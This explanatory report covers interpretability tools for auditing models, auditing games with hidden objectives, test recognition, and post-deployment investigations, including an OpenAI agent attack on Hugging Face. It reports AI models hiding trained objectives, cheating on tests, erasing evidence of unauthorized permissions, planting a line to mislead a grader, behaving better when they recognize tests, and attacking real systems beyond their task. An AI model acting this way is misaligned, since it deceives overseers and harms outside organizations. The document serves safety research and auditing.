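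*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle can also reconstruct the nearby text from the activations and answer from that, as any reader of the text could. It lists vagueness and invented answers among the other known faults. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found that rewording a question could change their oracles' scores by 10%. When they asked one oracle to explain a model's answer to a query about bypassing electronic locks, it came up with a theory about memorable brand names.

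Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' own tool, the natural-language autoencoder or NLA, needs no question. It takes in a single activation and returns a few short paragraphs. Nobody knows what the correct description of an activation is, so, as Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* explains, the developers train a second model to rebuild the activation from the text and treat a description as good if the rebuilt version is accurate. Training minimizes

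‖h − R(z)‖²

where z is the description and R(z) is the activation that the second model rebuilds from it. The finished NLAs recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in activations, on a scale where always guessing the average activation scores zero.

In a typical example, Claude Opus 4.6 was given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and completed the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". The NLA's description already mentioned a rabbit at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description, along with related words, and converted both the original and edited descriptions into activations. They then steered the model with the difference between the two, and the rhyme changed as intended about half the time.

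NLA descriptions contain many false statements. Given a text about Korean history, for example, an NLA may name a source that the text doesn't mention. Claims are more reliable when they concern the general theme rather than details, or when they recur at several points in a text. Testers can check claims about a text's content by reading the text, but they can't check claims about what the model believed or intended that way.

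Šekrst and Geld object to the way developers score the descriptions. They argue that a sentence may contain enough information to rebuild an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does, just as a cloakroom ticket lets the attendant find the right coat without describing it. Steering partly answers this objection by showing that something in the edited description corresponds to something the model uses, but it doesn't establish what that something should be called.

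In another experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues told Opus 4.6 in its instructions that even numbers earned a reward, then asked it for an odd number. It almost always gave an even one. They edited the NLA's descriptions to say that even numbers earned a penalty, steered the model with the difference between the two versions, and got more odd numbers. They take this as evidence that the NLA had captured the model's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld reply that a representation of the instructions, or a disposition to produce even numbers, would respond the same way. Whether or not it was a belief, an auditor can conclude that the model was using something about the reward that it never mentioned in its replies.

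NLAs can bring out information that a model doesn't report when asked. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked Qwen3-8B to name the native language of people who had written essays in English. For almost every wording of the question, the model did better when given an NLA's descriptions of its own activations than when given the essay. The activations of a model that screens written applications could therefore contain information about applicants' native languages that doesn't appear in its answers to an auditor. To find out whether the model uses that information, the auditor would have to change its input or activations and check whether its decisions change.

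### Auditing games

To test whether examining a model's internals helps auditors, researchers train a flaw into a model and ask people who don't know about it to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran such an auditing game in 2025. They gave a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku documents describing a fictional study of reward models, which score another model's answers during training. The study listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly shared, such as scoring recipes higher if they included chocolate and answers lower if they advised seeing a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so.

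Four teams looked for the hidden objective, and three found it. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that success relied heavily on samples of the training data, and that the team without those samples failed. That team couldn't see the model's weights either, so the result suggests that greater access helps but doesn't show how much the internal tools contributed.

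In Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, AI agents played the same game, which they could do many times without remembering the answer. Single agents found the objective in 13% of attempts, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search of the training data were both key to winning.

It can be hard to separate what a tool reveals about a model's internals from what it reveals about the training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that agents with a sparse autoencoder had succeeded when the autoencoder's training data included the fictional documents and failed when it didn't, so the autoencoder may have been an indirect way to search the training data. They repeated the game with tools trained only on general text. Agents with an NLA could find the objective even without access to the documents, while sparse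 autoencoders didn't reliably help.

That is the best evidence so far that an internal tool can replace access to training data, but the test conditions favoured the tool. The NLA started out as a copy of the audited model, so it had indirectly learned from the documents. It also had to read the right layer. NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but never the idea that connected them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose the earlier layer because previous work had found that idea there, and the auditor of an unfamiliar model would have no such work to rely on.

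That earlier work, by Lindsey and colleagues, makes a stronger case. They found a feature for the reward models' biases that was active in all 100 short conversations they tested, but in only 1 of 100 when they removed the conversation format. The model had a habit of adding a rhyme about its own poem after finishing it. Suppressing the features related to the biases cut the probability of such a rhyme from about 48% to 12%. So the model used this information, although the remaining 12% shows that either the features weren't the whole cause or the suppression was incomplete.

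A single planted flaw can't show how well a tool works in general. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) contains 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, hostility to AI regulation or a preference for Russia's interests. Four models have each behaviour. Two learned it from example conversations and two from documents describing it, and one model in each pair was trained more strongly than the other not to confess.

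The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it had one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran every configuration 16 times on every model.

| What the agent had besides chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
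| Text completion, with a second model writing varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with varied prompts | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the model's replies, with varied prompts | 51.6% |
| Records of conversations from Petri, an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools are all black-box, meaning they don't examine the model's internals. In text completion, the model continues a document instead of answering a user. For one behaviour, giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, the most helpful technique was having the model write the user's messages. The model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then checked how the model treated people from other companies. The agent found this behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another. None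 of the internal tools helped with this behaviour.

Internal tools helped on some models. The agent tried five: two kinds of steering, sparse autoencoders, activation oracles, and the logit lens, which converts activations partway through a model into guesses at the next word. Among models with the milder training against confessing, internal tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9% if the models had learned from documents, but left it at about 34% if they had learned from conversations. Among models with the stronger training, internal tools lowered the average success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

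These results do not show that outputs contain more evidence than activations. The three black-box tools did no better than chat without a second model to write the prompts, so their lead over internal tools depends on how much help the agent had in using each one. Text completion was also particularly suited to models that had learned from documents, since it has them produce more documents. On the hardest group of models, which had learned from conversations and received the stronger training, no tool beat chat by more than 2.1 points.

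### Why good tools didn't help the agent

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools' output without the agent, by asking another model whether the output pointed to the hidden behaviour. Tools that did well on this test often failed to raise the agent's success rate. The researchers read through the runs and found three problems.

In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never tried it. When the agent could choose the first words of a reply, it often picked words the model would probably have written anyway.

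Other tools misled the agent. Honesty steering often produced admissions of faults the models didn't have, and the agent spent its time investigating them. An agent that read Petri's summaries asked the model about a third as many questions of its own, and in half of these runs it used those questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation.

Sometimes the agent had the evidence but couldn't tell what it meant. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that recognized the test cases. The sparse autoencoder returned features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. These are a good clue for someone who already suspects cheating, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code.

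The same tool gave a clearer clue about the model that opposed AI regulation. Features about regulation and criticism of government raised the agent's success from 1 of 16 runs to 8, though the agent succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with each of two of the black-box tools. The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, is a small model by current standards, and a stronger one might make better use of the same evidence.

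### Behaviour that nobody planted

A planted behaviour may be unusually easy to detect in a model's internals. When a model is hiding the word "moon", a concept that appears nowhere in the conversation shows up in its activations, and an auditor can look for concepts that don't belong. Most questions about real decisions are different. For example, the cause of Gemma's error with "max" and "min" was part of the prompt, so it would not have stood out as a concept that didn't belong.

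In August 2026, Karvonen and colleagues used experiments from CHIVE, their prompt-editing pipeline, to test internal tools on such cases. They gave a conversation and a proposed prompt edit to a predictor, Claude Opus 4.8. It estimated the probability that the edit would change the frequency of some behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. CHIVE had already made the edits, so the answers were known. In some versions of the test, the predictor could also query an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder up to five times.

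None of the three tools improved its predictions. On 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B, the tools changed its score by between −0.012 and +0.004, depending on the settings, on a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. Each of these differences was small enough to be due to chance. The result was the same for claims about Qwen3-8B, and when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions. Karvonen and colleagues also had Claude Fable 5 search overnight for better prompts and settings for each tool, without success.

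The tools changed the predictor's answers, but they improved some and worsened others, and the effects cancelled out. Their output usually mentioned both what the edit would change and the behaviour in question, but almost never included a claim that one caused the other. NLA descriptions included such a claim for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect. One would expect this from tools that find information without testing whether the model uses it.

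Bazzani and Mossing got a similar result with planted hints. They tested whether an NLA's description could show that a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Performance improved early in training and then leveled off, even when they gave the NLA activations from more layers. They suggest that activations may hold little information about what the model would have done otherwise.

CHIVE's test has limits that weaken the case against the tools. Karvonen and colleagues excluded steering and activation patching, the tools best suited to establishing causes, because a predictor that can change the model comes close to running the experiment it is supposed to predict. They also left out attribution graphs. Nobody knows how high a perfect tool could have scored, since the effect of some edits may be impossible to predict without trying them.

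The choice of behaviours matters too, because each had a cause that someone could isolate by editing the prompt. In such cases, an auditor should just do that. Internal tools are most valuable when no edit can identify the cause, for example when a model may have a motive it doesn't state. Karvonen and colleagues accept this, but argue that failure on questions with known answers is a bad sign for questions without them. Their argument is reasonable, but it is weaker for planted or hidden objectives, where the same kinds of tools have helped.

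People often defend tools like NLAs by saying they suggest explanations that other methods can then check. In one case, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. NLA descriptions kept referring to the user as a Russian speaker long before the reply. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which the prompts had been translated into English but the answers had not.

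Karvonen and colleagues asked two older Claude models to guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. Opus 4.1 included the right explanation in its first three guesses in all ten attempts, and Opus 4.5 did so in six. Results were similar or better for the other three published cases of this kind. A developer might have found the faulty data without the NLA, but a list of guesses gives less reason to look for it than seeing "Russian" repeatedly in the NLA's descriptions.

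### What developers use internal evidence for

Anthropic now uses tools for examining model internals when it audits its models, and it describes these audits in system cards, the reports developers publish with new models. According to Karvonen and colleagues, Anthropic used these tools for the Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos 5 cards to investigate questions such as whether a model was thinking about how it would be graded, had negative emotions it didn't express, or recognized tests (covered in the next section). The cards include warnings about how far to trust most of these findings.

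Examining a model's internals can provide evidence against deception as well as for it. During the audit of Opus 4.6, the researchers noticed that the model sometimes ignored the results of its tools. In one case they had rigged a calculator to return 492 when the correct answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. An auditor might have suspected deception, but NLA descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer while reading the question and used that instead of the calculator's result. An attribution graph supported this account.

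The findings about Claude Mythos Preview were more worrying. An early version found a way to gain permissions it wasn't supposed to have and then removed the evidence. Bazzani and Mossing report that NLA descriptions described the clean-up as an attempt to avoid detection. In another case, the model was told not to use macros but used one anyway, and put the line `No_macro_used=True` at the top of its script. The NLA output described this as a trick to mislead the grader.

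In both cases, anyone reading the record of what the model did would already have had the same suspicion. The NLA added support for a particular motive, and claims about motive are the hardest to check. NLAs contribute more when nothing in the record looks suspicious. Bazzani and Mossing give an example from Claude Opus 4.8's training. With the help of NLAs, researchers found that the model sometimes seemed to be thinking about a grader, although neither the prompt nor its reply mentioned one.

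### The case for readable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks that for many important decisions, people shouldn't have to do any of this. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she argued that an explanation added to an opaque model can't be completely faithful, because one that matched the model in every case could replace it. An explanation that matches in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the person affected doesn't know which group their case is in.

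Rudin also denies that readable models have to be less accurate. When the data consists of meaningful facts, such as age, income or past convictions, she finds that simple models often do as well as complicated ones. Her best-known example predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. It predicts another arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everyone else, it predicts no arrest. On data from Florida, these rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, the commercial tool that ProPublica investigated.

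She suggests that nobody should use an opaque model for a high-stakes decision if a readable one performs equally well. A milder version of her proposal would require anyone selling an opaque model to report how well readable models do on the same task, because the seller otherwise has little reason to look for a readable one.

A readable model can still treat people in ways a court might forbid. The rules about reoffending, for example, treat young men differently from young women. But anyone who reads the rules can see this and object, whereas finding the same difference in a neural network could take a paired test or a search through its activations.

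Alex John London, a philosopher, replied in 2019 that medicine relies on treatments that work for reasons nobody fully understands. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. On this view, carefully measuring a system's accuracy matters more than explaining how it works. The comparison suits diagnosis better than lending, because a hospital can usually find out whether a patient had the disease, while a lender can't find out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Those applicants also have a claim to know why they were refused, even if the system is accurate on average.

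People may also fail to benefit from a readable model. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) asked people to estimate apartment prices with a model's help. Those who could see how the model worked were better at predicting its output but worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. This is a reason to doubt that a busy loan officer would catch a readable model's errors. It matters less for an auditor or a court, which can spend weeks on a single rule.

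The most serious limit on Rudin's proposal is that no readable model can hold a conversation or write software. Where a language model is the only option, examining its internals is worth doing despite the poor results so far. But lenders and courts can often use a readable model instead. A lender could use a language model to copy an applicant's income from a payslip, since a clerk can check the figure, and use a scorecard to make the decision.

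## Does a system decide in tests as it does in use?

A lender might test a language model that copies incomes from payslips on 3,000 clean scans. Real applicants will also send crumpled payslips and photographs taken at an angle. After the test, the lender may rewrite the model's instructions, or its supplier may switch to a newer model without telling anyone. A model can also detect that it is being tested and act differently as a result. This hardly matters for payslips, but it matters a great deal to a developer testing whether an agent will break rules when it detects no monitoring.

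### The tested system and the one in use

Williams and colleagues point out that developers fill safety tests with invented scenarios and with prompts chosen for being difficult or dangerous, so a model can easily fail more often in a test than in use.

Results can also differ when the inputs are the same. For its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, tested several variants of an OpenAI model. All ran on the same checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) but had different safeguards. SecureBio asked each variant for help with evading screening. Variants with the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products always refused. An early variant without the separate biological filters rarely refused, so the model itself provided very little of the protection. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every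 request. The system therefore changed during testing, which began on October 26, about three weeks before OpenAI released the model on November 17.

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the same model's hacking ability with safeguards disabled. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AISI, 2026) warns that the results don't reflect how the model performs with safeguards on, as in public use. Someone who wants to know what happens if the safeguards fail needs these results, but a customer needs results from tests with the safeguards on.

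### Measuring test recognition

A tester can ask a model whether a conversation is a test, but also needs to ask about real conversations to interpret the answers. A model that says yes for 80% of tests and 75% of real conversations can barely tell them apart. The question may also lead the model to consider that it is being tested when it otherwise would not have.

Testers can also look for remarks about testing in what the model writes. Nolan (2025), in *'I think you're testing me'*, quotes Claude Sonnet 4.5 telling safety researchers, "I'd prefer if we were just honest about what's happening." Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that Neo Research found test recognition in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro too. More often, testers have a second model search the chain of thought. OpenAI counts a broader category there called metagaming, which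 is reasoning about grading, rewards or oversight instead of only about the situation in the prompt. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, say that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. But these searches miss cases where a model recognizes a test and doesn't write it down, so a lower count could mean either that the tests have become more realistic or that the model mentions them less often.

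Neither method shows how much recognition changes the results. Suppose a model recognizes a fraction r of test cases, misbehaves at rate a in those, and misbehaves at rate b in the rest. The test will then show

misbehaviour in the test = r·a + (1 − r)·b

If a model recognizes 80% of test cases as tests and behaves perfectly in them, but misbehaves in 5% of the others, the test will show a misbehavior rate of 1%. In real use, if nothing looks like a test, the rate will be 5%. To estimate how often the model misbehaves when it recognizes a test and when it doesn't, a tester has to change whether the model recognizes the test while keeping the task the same.

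Anthropic tried this for the Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card in 2025 by suppressing some of the model's internal features. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, explains the experiment in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*. Anthropic picked out features that had become much more prominent during alignment training, many of them related to fakeness, such as "fake or suspicious content" and "fictional content". When some of these were suppressed, the model mentioned being in a test much less often and showed more misaligned behaviour. Both changes made it more like its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, which suggests that part of the newer model's better score came from recognizing tests.

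This is stronger evidence than a count of remarks, because Anthropic intervened and the behaviour changed. But exactly what the intervention removed is still unclear. A feature for fictional content presumably has other functions too, and a model that can no longer detect that a story is fake may behave worse for reasons unrelated to testing.

Recognition has become more common since then. Apollo Research found it in 41.1% of samples from GPT-6 Astra at a high reasoning setting, according to the trade outlet Forkast. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a finding from OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing tests than GPT-6 Astra. The two models scored about the same on most alignment tests. Mowshowitz takes equal scores as a sign that OpenAI is losing ground, because tests become more misleading as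 models get better at spotting them. That may be right, but a count of signs doesn't show which way recognition moved the scores, or by how much. OpenAI conceded a more modest point in September, when it added to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that seeing no failures in its tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

### What the model thinks the test is for

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that each of six models at OpenAI made the right choice less often in tests than in comparable real situations. The situations came from long tasks in which an agent runs into a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and must decide how to respond. This is the reverse of the usual worry, which is that models behave better in tests than in use.

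Hsu and Arnesen also varied what they told the agents. Telling them only that they were being tested made no significant difference. Telling them what the test measured shifted the results substantially, and giving them a false purpose shifted the results substantially in the opposite direction. The gap between tests and real use was also largest for the models that most often wrote down a wrong guess about the test's purpose. For example, an agent that thinks a test measures whether it can finish a job might ignore a warning that it would respect in real use. The real situations used for comparison may differ from the tests in other ways, so the gap could have several causes, but the experiment with the instructions doesn't depend on that comparison.

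A small outside test of Claude Fable 5.2 fits this result. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the model a task with a tempting way to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs. When the prompt opened with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, it cheated in 7%. The same line barely changed the cheating rate of the previous version, Fable 5.1, which fell from 57% to 53%. The line may have worked because it mentioned behaviour as well as testing, which revealed the test's purpose. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

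### Mistaking the real world for a test

A model that thinks its honesty is being tested has a reason to hold back, but one that thinks it is in a hacking exercise has a reason to go further, because the aim is to break in. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during such exercises. Each model had to obtain secret information from a fictional target, with no instructions about which systems were in scope. It was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake in the exercises, which an outside partner had built, left the connection open.

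In July, Anthropic disclosed three of the incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and treated them more as operational failures. The models had kept calling their surroundings a simulation, so they seemed to have attacked real systems by mistake. In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation and said it should have avoided making strong claims about Claude's beliefs from Claude's statements alone.

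In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, probably all belonging to security companies that scan new software. The model used credentials from one of these systems to enter a company's live database.

To find out whether this was an honest mistake, Anthropic showed the model's tool results from the incident, one at a time, to fresh copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged 79% of the results to be likely signs of a real system. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly acknowledged such signs in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. Some of this difference is reasonable, because the copies hadn't read the instruction that there was no internet, and a model that had read it should need stronger evidence.

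Another experiment avoids this problem. Anthropic returned to the point where the model was about to commit to its plan, edited the latest results to look more clearly real, and let it continue. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted against outside systems stayed at about 45%. If the model had been attacking because it thought nothing was real, it should have attacked less often after the edit. It gave up its original route only when the results included an explicit statement that it was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays.

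The model's most recent activity seems to have mattered more. A reminder to stay within the task's scope stopped the model in 90% of replays when placed immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when placed three turns earlier.

Anthropic also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether it might be causing real harm. The model acknowledged the possibility 13% of the time, and 27% of the time when the question came as a private note that its operators wouldn't read. A model's answer to whether it is in a test probably depends on the wording in a similar way. The model's reasoning called its surroundings simulated in 234 actions. In 44 of those, NLA descriptions of its activations included signs that the surroundings were real. Anthropic treats the NLA finding as weak evidence.

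The other models reasoned differently. An internal research model spent a long time checking whether the internet was real and wrongly decided that it was a replica. It stopped when it recognized the name of a real company, but when Anthropic replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. Claude Opus 4.7 knew that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise permitted the attack, partly because the company shared a name with the fictional target. Clues that nobody had authorized the attack made it much less likely to continue. Anthropic has done less analysis of the fourth incident, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

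Anthropic concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards whatever reading of the evidence let them carry on, and that they pursued the task recklessly. It found no goals beyond the task, no attempts to hide evidence, and no sign that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. Anthropic had seen milder forms of both faults before, but its tests before release hadn't led it to expect anything this serious. None of those tests had combined mixed signs about whether the setting was real with a hacking task that had no permitted solution.

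Anthropic has since built such a test. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. The newer models did so only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true in this test. The test therefore can't show what they would do if they mistook a real setting for a simulated one, and Anthropic is cautious about applying the results to the real world.

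Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident in which Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the live internet during a test by AISI. AISI had given the model internet access on purpose, whereas some other cases of this kind began with a configuration mistake.

### Tests made from real use

One remedy is to turn real failures into tests. OpenAI did this after incidents with a model that worked on long tasks inside the company, and reports that improving on these tests led to safer behaviour in use. It also retrained the model and added monitoring, so it is hard to tell how much the tests contributed. Such tests also cover only the kinds of failure that have already happened.

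OpenAI's replays of past conversations cover a wider range of situations. They are also harder to recognize as tests, because everything up to the new model's reply is real. Williams and colleagues found that models showed signs of recognizing a test about as often in replays as in real traffic, and far less often than in traditional tests.

The researchers measured how much the differences between the replay and the live product distorted their forecasts by running GPT-5.4 on its own conversations from after its release, as well as on the earlier ones with GPT-5.2. If the replay had matched the live product perfectly, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. The worst actual forecast was off by a factor of 21.

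Reproducing the live product is especially hard when testing agents. If a replayed agent opens a file, the test has to supply the contents, and the original file may have changed or disappeared. Williams and colleagues had another model make up the tools' results, an approach they describe as promising. OpenAI has already used the method for a forecast in the GPT-6 Astra system card, based on replays of its own staff's work with Codex, its coding agent.

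The main experiments replayed only one reply per conversation, whereas during its incident Mythos 5 took more than 1,800 actions and changed its account of what was real. The experiments also left out business customers and conversations with file attachments, so they would have excluded a lender's payslips for both reasons.

Outside testers usually can't use the method with private conversations, because OpenAI and other developers generally can't share them. Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, a public collection of chats, as a substitute. The forecasts were weaker but still informative.

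### Checking which model is in service

Test results apply to one version of a system, so somebody has to check that customers are getting that version. An auditor with access to the developer's servers can compare fingerprints, which are short strings of characters that a standard program computes from a file of weights. Changing even one weight changes the fingerprint, so if the file in service has the same fingerprint as the file that the auditor tested, the weights are the same. The comparison also has to include the instructions, filters and tools, because SecureBio's variants all shared a checkpoint, yet some refused requests that another answered.

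A customer can't inspect the servers but can send the same prompts at intervals and compare the answers. Suppose the tested version refused 50 of 1,000 borderline requests and the version in service refuses 80. If nothing had changed, a difference that large would arise by chance less than once in a hundred comparisons. With 5 and 8 refusals out of 100, the customer couldn't tell whether the system had changed.

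Matching answers are weaker evidence than different ones, because an update may affect only requests the customer didn't send. A supplier that knows which requests come from an auditor could also route them to a better-behaved version. Auditors can make this harder by sending their prompts from ordinary accounts, mixed in with routine requests.

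## How are decisions examined after deployment?

Once a lender has confirmed that the model in service is the one it tested, it can monitor the model's decisions, and people outside the company can do some monitoring too. Much of this is routine counting. But after a serious failure, investigators may have to work out from records what a system did and why, as three researchers did in the summer of 2026 after agents at OpenAI attacked another company.

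### Routine checks

A lender can compare outcomes between groups every month. If it approves 60% of 1,000 men and 55% of 1,000 women, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in forty. With 200 men and 200 women, chance would produce such a gap about one time in three, so a small lender has to pool several months of data before the gap is good evidence of a real difference.

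The lender can also track repayments by the people it approved. If women miss fewer payments than men, the model may be applying a higher standard to women. But the averages can mislead, because one group may contain more very safe borrowers. It is fairer to compare only people who narrowly got a loan.

A drift check compares today's inputs with the ones in the original test. Lenders often use the population stability index, which sorts applicants into bands and adds up

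(nᵢ − tᵢ) · ln(nᵢ / tᵢ)

over all the bands, where tᵢ is the share of applicants in band i during the test and nᵢ is the share now.

| Income | Share in the test | Share now | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 35% | 0.084 |
| Middle | 50% | 45% | 0.005 |
| High | 30% | 20% | 0.041 |
| Total | | | 0.130 |

A common rule of thumb is that an index below 0.1 means little has changed and one above 0.25 means a lot has. An index of 0.13 is a reason to look, but it doesn't show that the decisions have got worse, since the model may handle low incomes well. If incomes stayed the same but people on middle incomes started missing payments because interest rates had risen, the index would stay at zero, and only repayment records would reveal the change.

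People outside the company don't have these figures, but they can ask users to donate records of the decisions they received, such as refusal letters or search results saved by a browser add-on. These records give a distorted picture because some users are more likely to donate than others. If a lender refuses 20% of applicants, and refused applicants are three times as likely as accepted ones to donate, 43% of the donated decisions will be refusals. Comparisons between groups are more reliable. If the lender refuses 20% of one group and 30% of another, and the same difference in donation rates applies to both, the donated figures will be 43% and 56%, so the second group will still have the higher refusal rate. The comparison becomes unreliable if a news story prompts refused people in only one of the groups to donate.

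Researchers can also simulate users by creating accounts and having a script or a language model operate them. Two accounts that behave identically except in one respect form a paired test. The test can run for weeks, so it suits systems that respond to a person's history, such as recommendation feeds. But simulated users tend to behave more regularly than real ones, and the results show how the system would treat such a person but don't show how many such people exist.

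### Re-running a logged decision

The lender can also run a counterfactual test on a real refusal from its log, an option outsiders rarely have.

With a language model, the lender has to run both the original application and the changed one many times. If the lender refused the applicant but only 50 of 100 runs of the original application end in refusal, the decision was close to a coin toss, and the applicant can complain about that whatever the results for the changed application.

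Re-running a decision works only if the log is complete enough to reconstruct it:

| The log should hold | Otherwise |
|---|---|
| The exact version of the model, with its instructions and filters | The re-run may test a different system |
| The full input, as the model received it | The tester may change a fact that never reached the model |
| Each tool the model used and what the tool returned | A repeated search may return something new |
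| Sampling settings, such as the temperature | Each answer may become more or less likely |
| What people saw, changed and approved | A clerk's decision may look like the model's, or the reverse |
| The time of each step | Nobody can tell what came first |

The law requires some of these records in some cases, but a log made for legal purposes may not include everything needed to re-run the decision. For example, it may include the applicant's form and the final decision but omit the summary of the form that another program wrote for the model.

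Audits can also miss violations when an agent can edit its own log. *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes an economic model by Joshua Gans and Richard Holden in which an agent can break a rule and then try to hide it. In their model, more frequent audits deter some violations but encourage the agent to conceal the rest more thoroughly. Suppose, using invented figures, that a company audits 20% of runs and evidence survives for half of the violations, so it catches 10% of them. If it doubles its audits and the agent hides more, so that evidence survives for only a quarter, the company still catches 10%. This prediction rests on assumptions about incentives, and nobody has measured whether real agents behave this way, but preventing agents from altering their logs is still a sensible precaution.

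### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents through ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. Each agent had to break into a practice program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data that proved it had succeeded. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 of them left messages for one another on an improvised message board, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI took at least a week after the first trouble to discover that its own models were responsible, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

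These agents were being tested and had no customers, but the harm was real. What had happened had to be reconstructed from records, as it would be for a product in use.

OpenAI let in three outside researchers: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days on site, spread over three visits between late July and mid-August. The researchers worked mainly from a copy of the message board, with over 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording what one agent read, wrote and did, including its raw chain of thought.

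Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the small pieces of text that language models read and write. *Humans can’t fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026) puts their total length at roughly 10,000 novels. Three people couldn't read that much in six days, so they had agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. The agents used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided for free.

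### Did they have the whole record?

At first the researchers had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the break-in. To see how much was missing, they randomly sampled messages from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. They could trace only three of the 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI repeated the check on about 300 such messages and traced a quarter of them. Most of the activity was therefore missing, and the transcripts the researchers had might not have been typical of the rest.

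For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simpler rule, a text search for the board's location in ExploitGym runs from the relevant week. Wijk and colleagues then drew 100 new messages, leaving out files, and had an AI agent search for the source of each:

| Result | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the agent and the exact action that wrote the message | 93 |
| Found the agent but not the exact action | 6 |
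| Found neither | 1 |

They concluded that agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. Many transcripts had gaps or broke off early, so they could read only a bit over 90% of the board's activity.

One miss in 100 gives an upper bound of about 4.7% on the miss rate, by the same kind of calculation that gives the "rule of 3" for zero failures. The sample therefore only just supports "over 95%". The check also compares one record with another, so it can't detect an agent that left no trace in either. The researchers did find agents communicating through other channels, but judged that those channels carried a small minority of the relevant messages.

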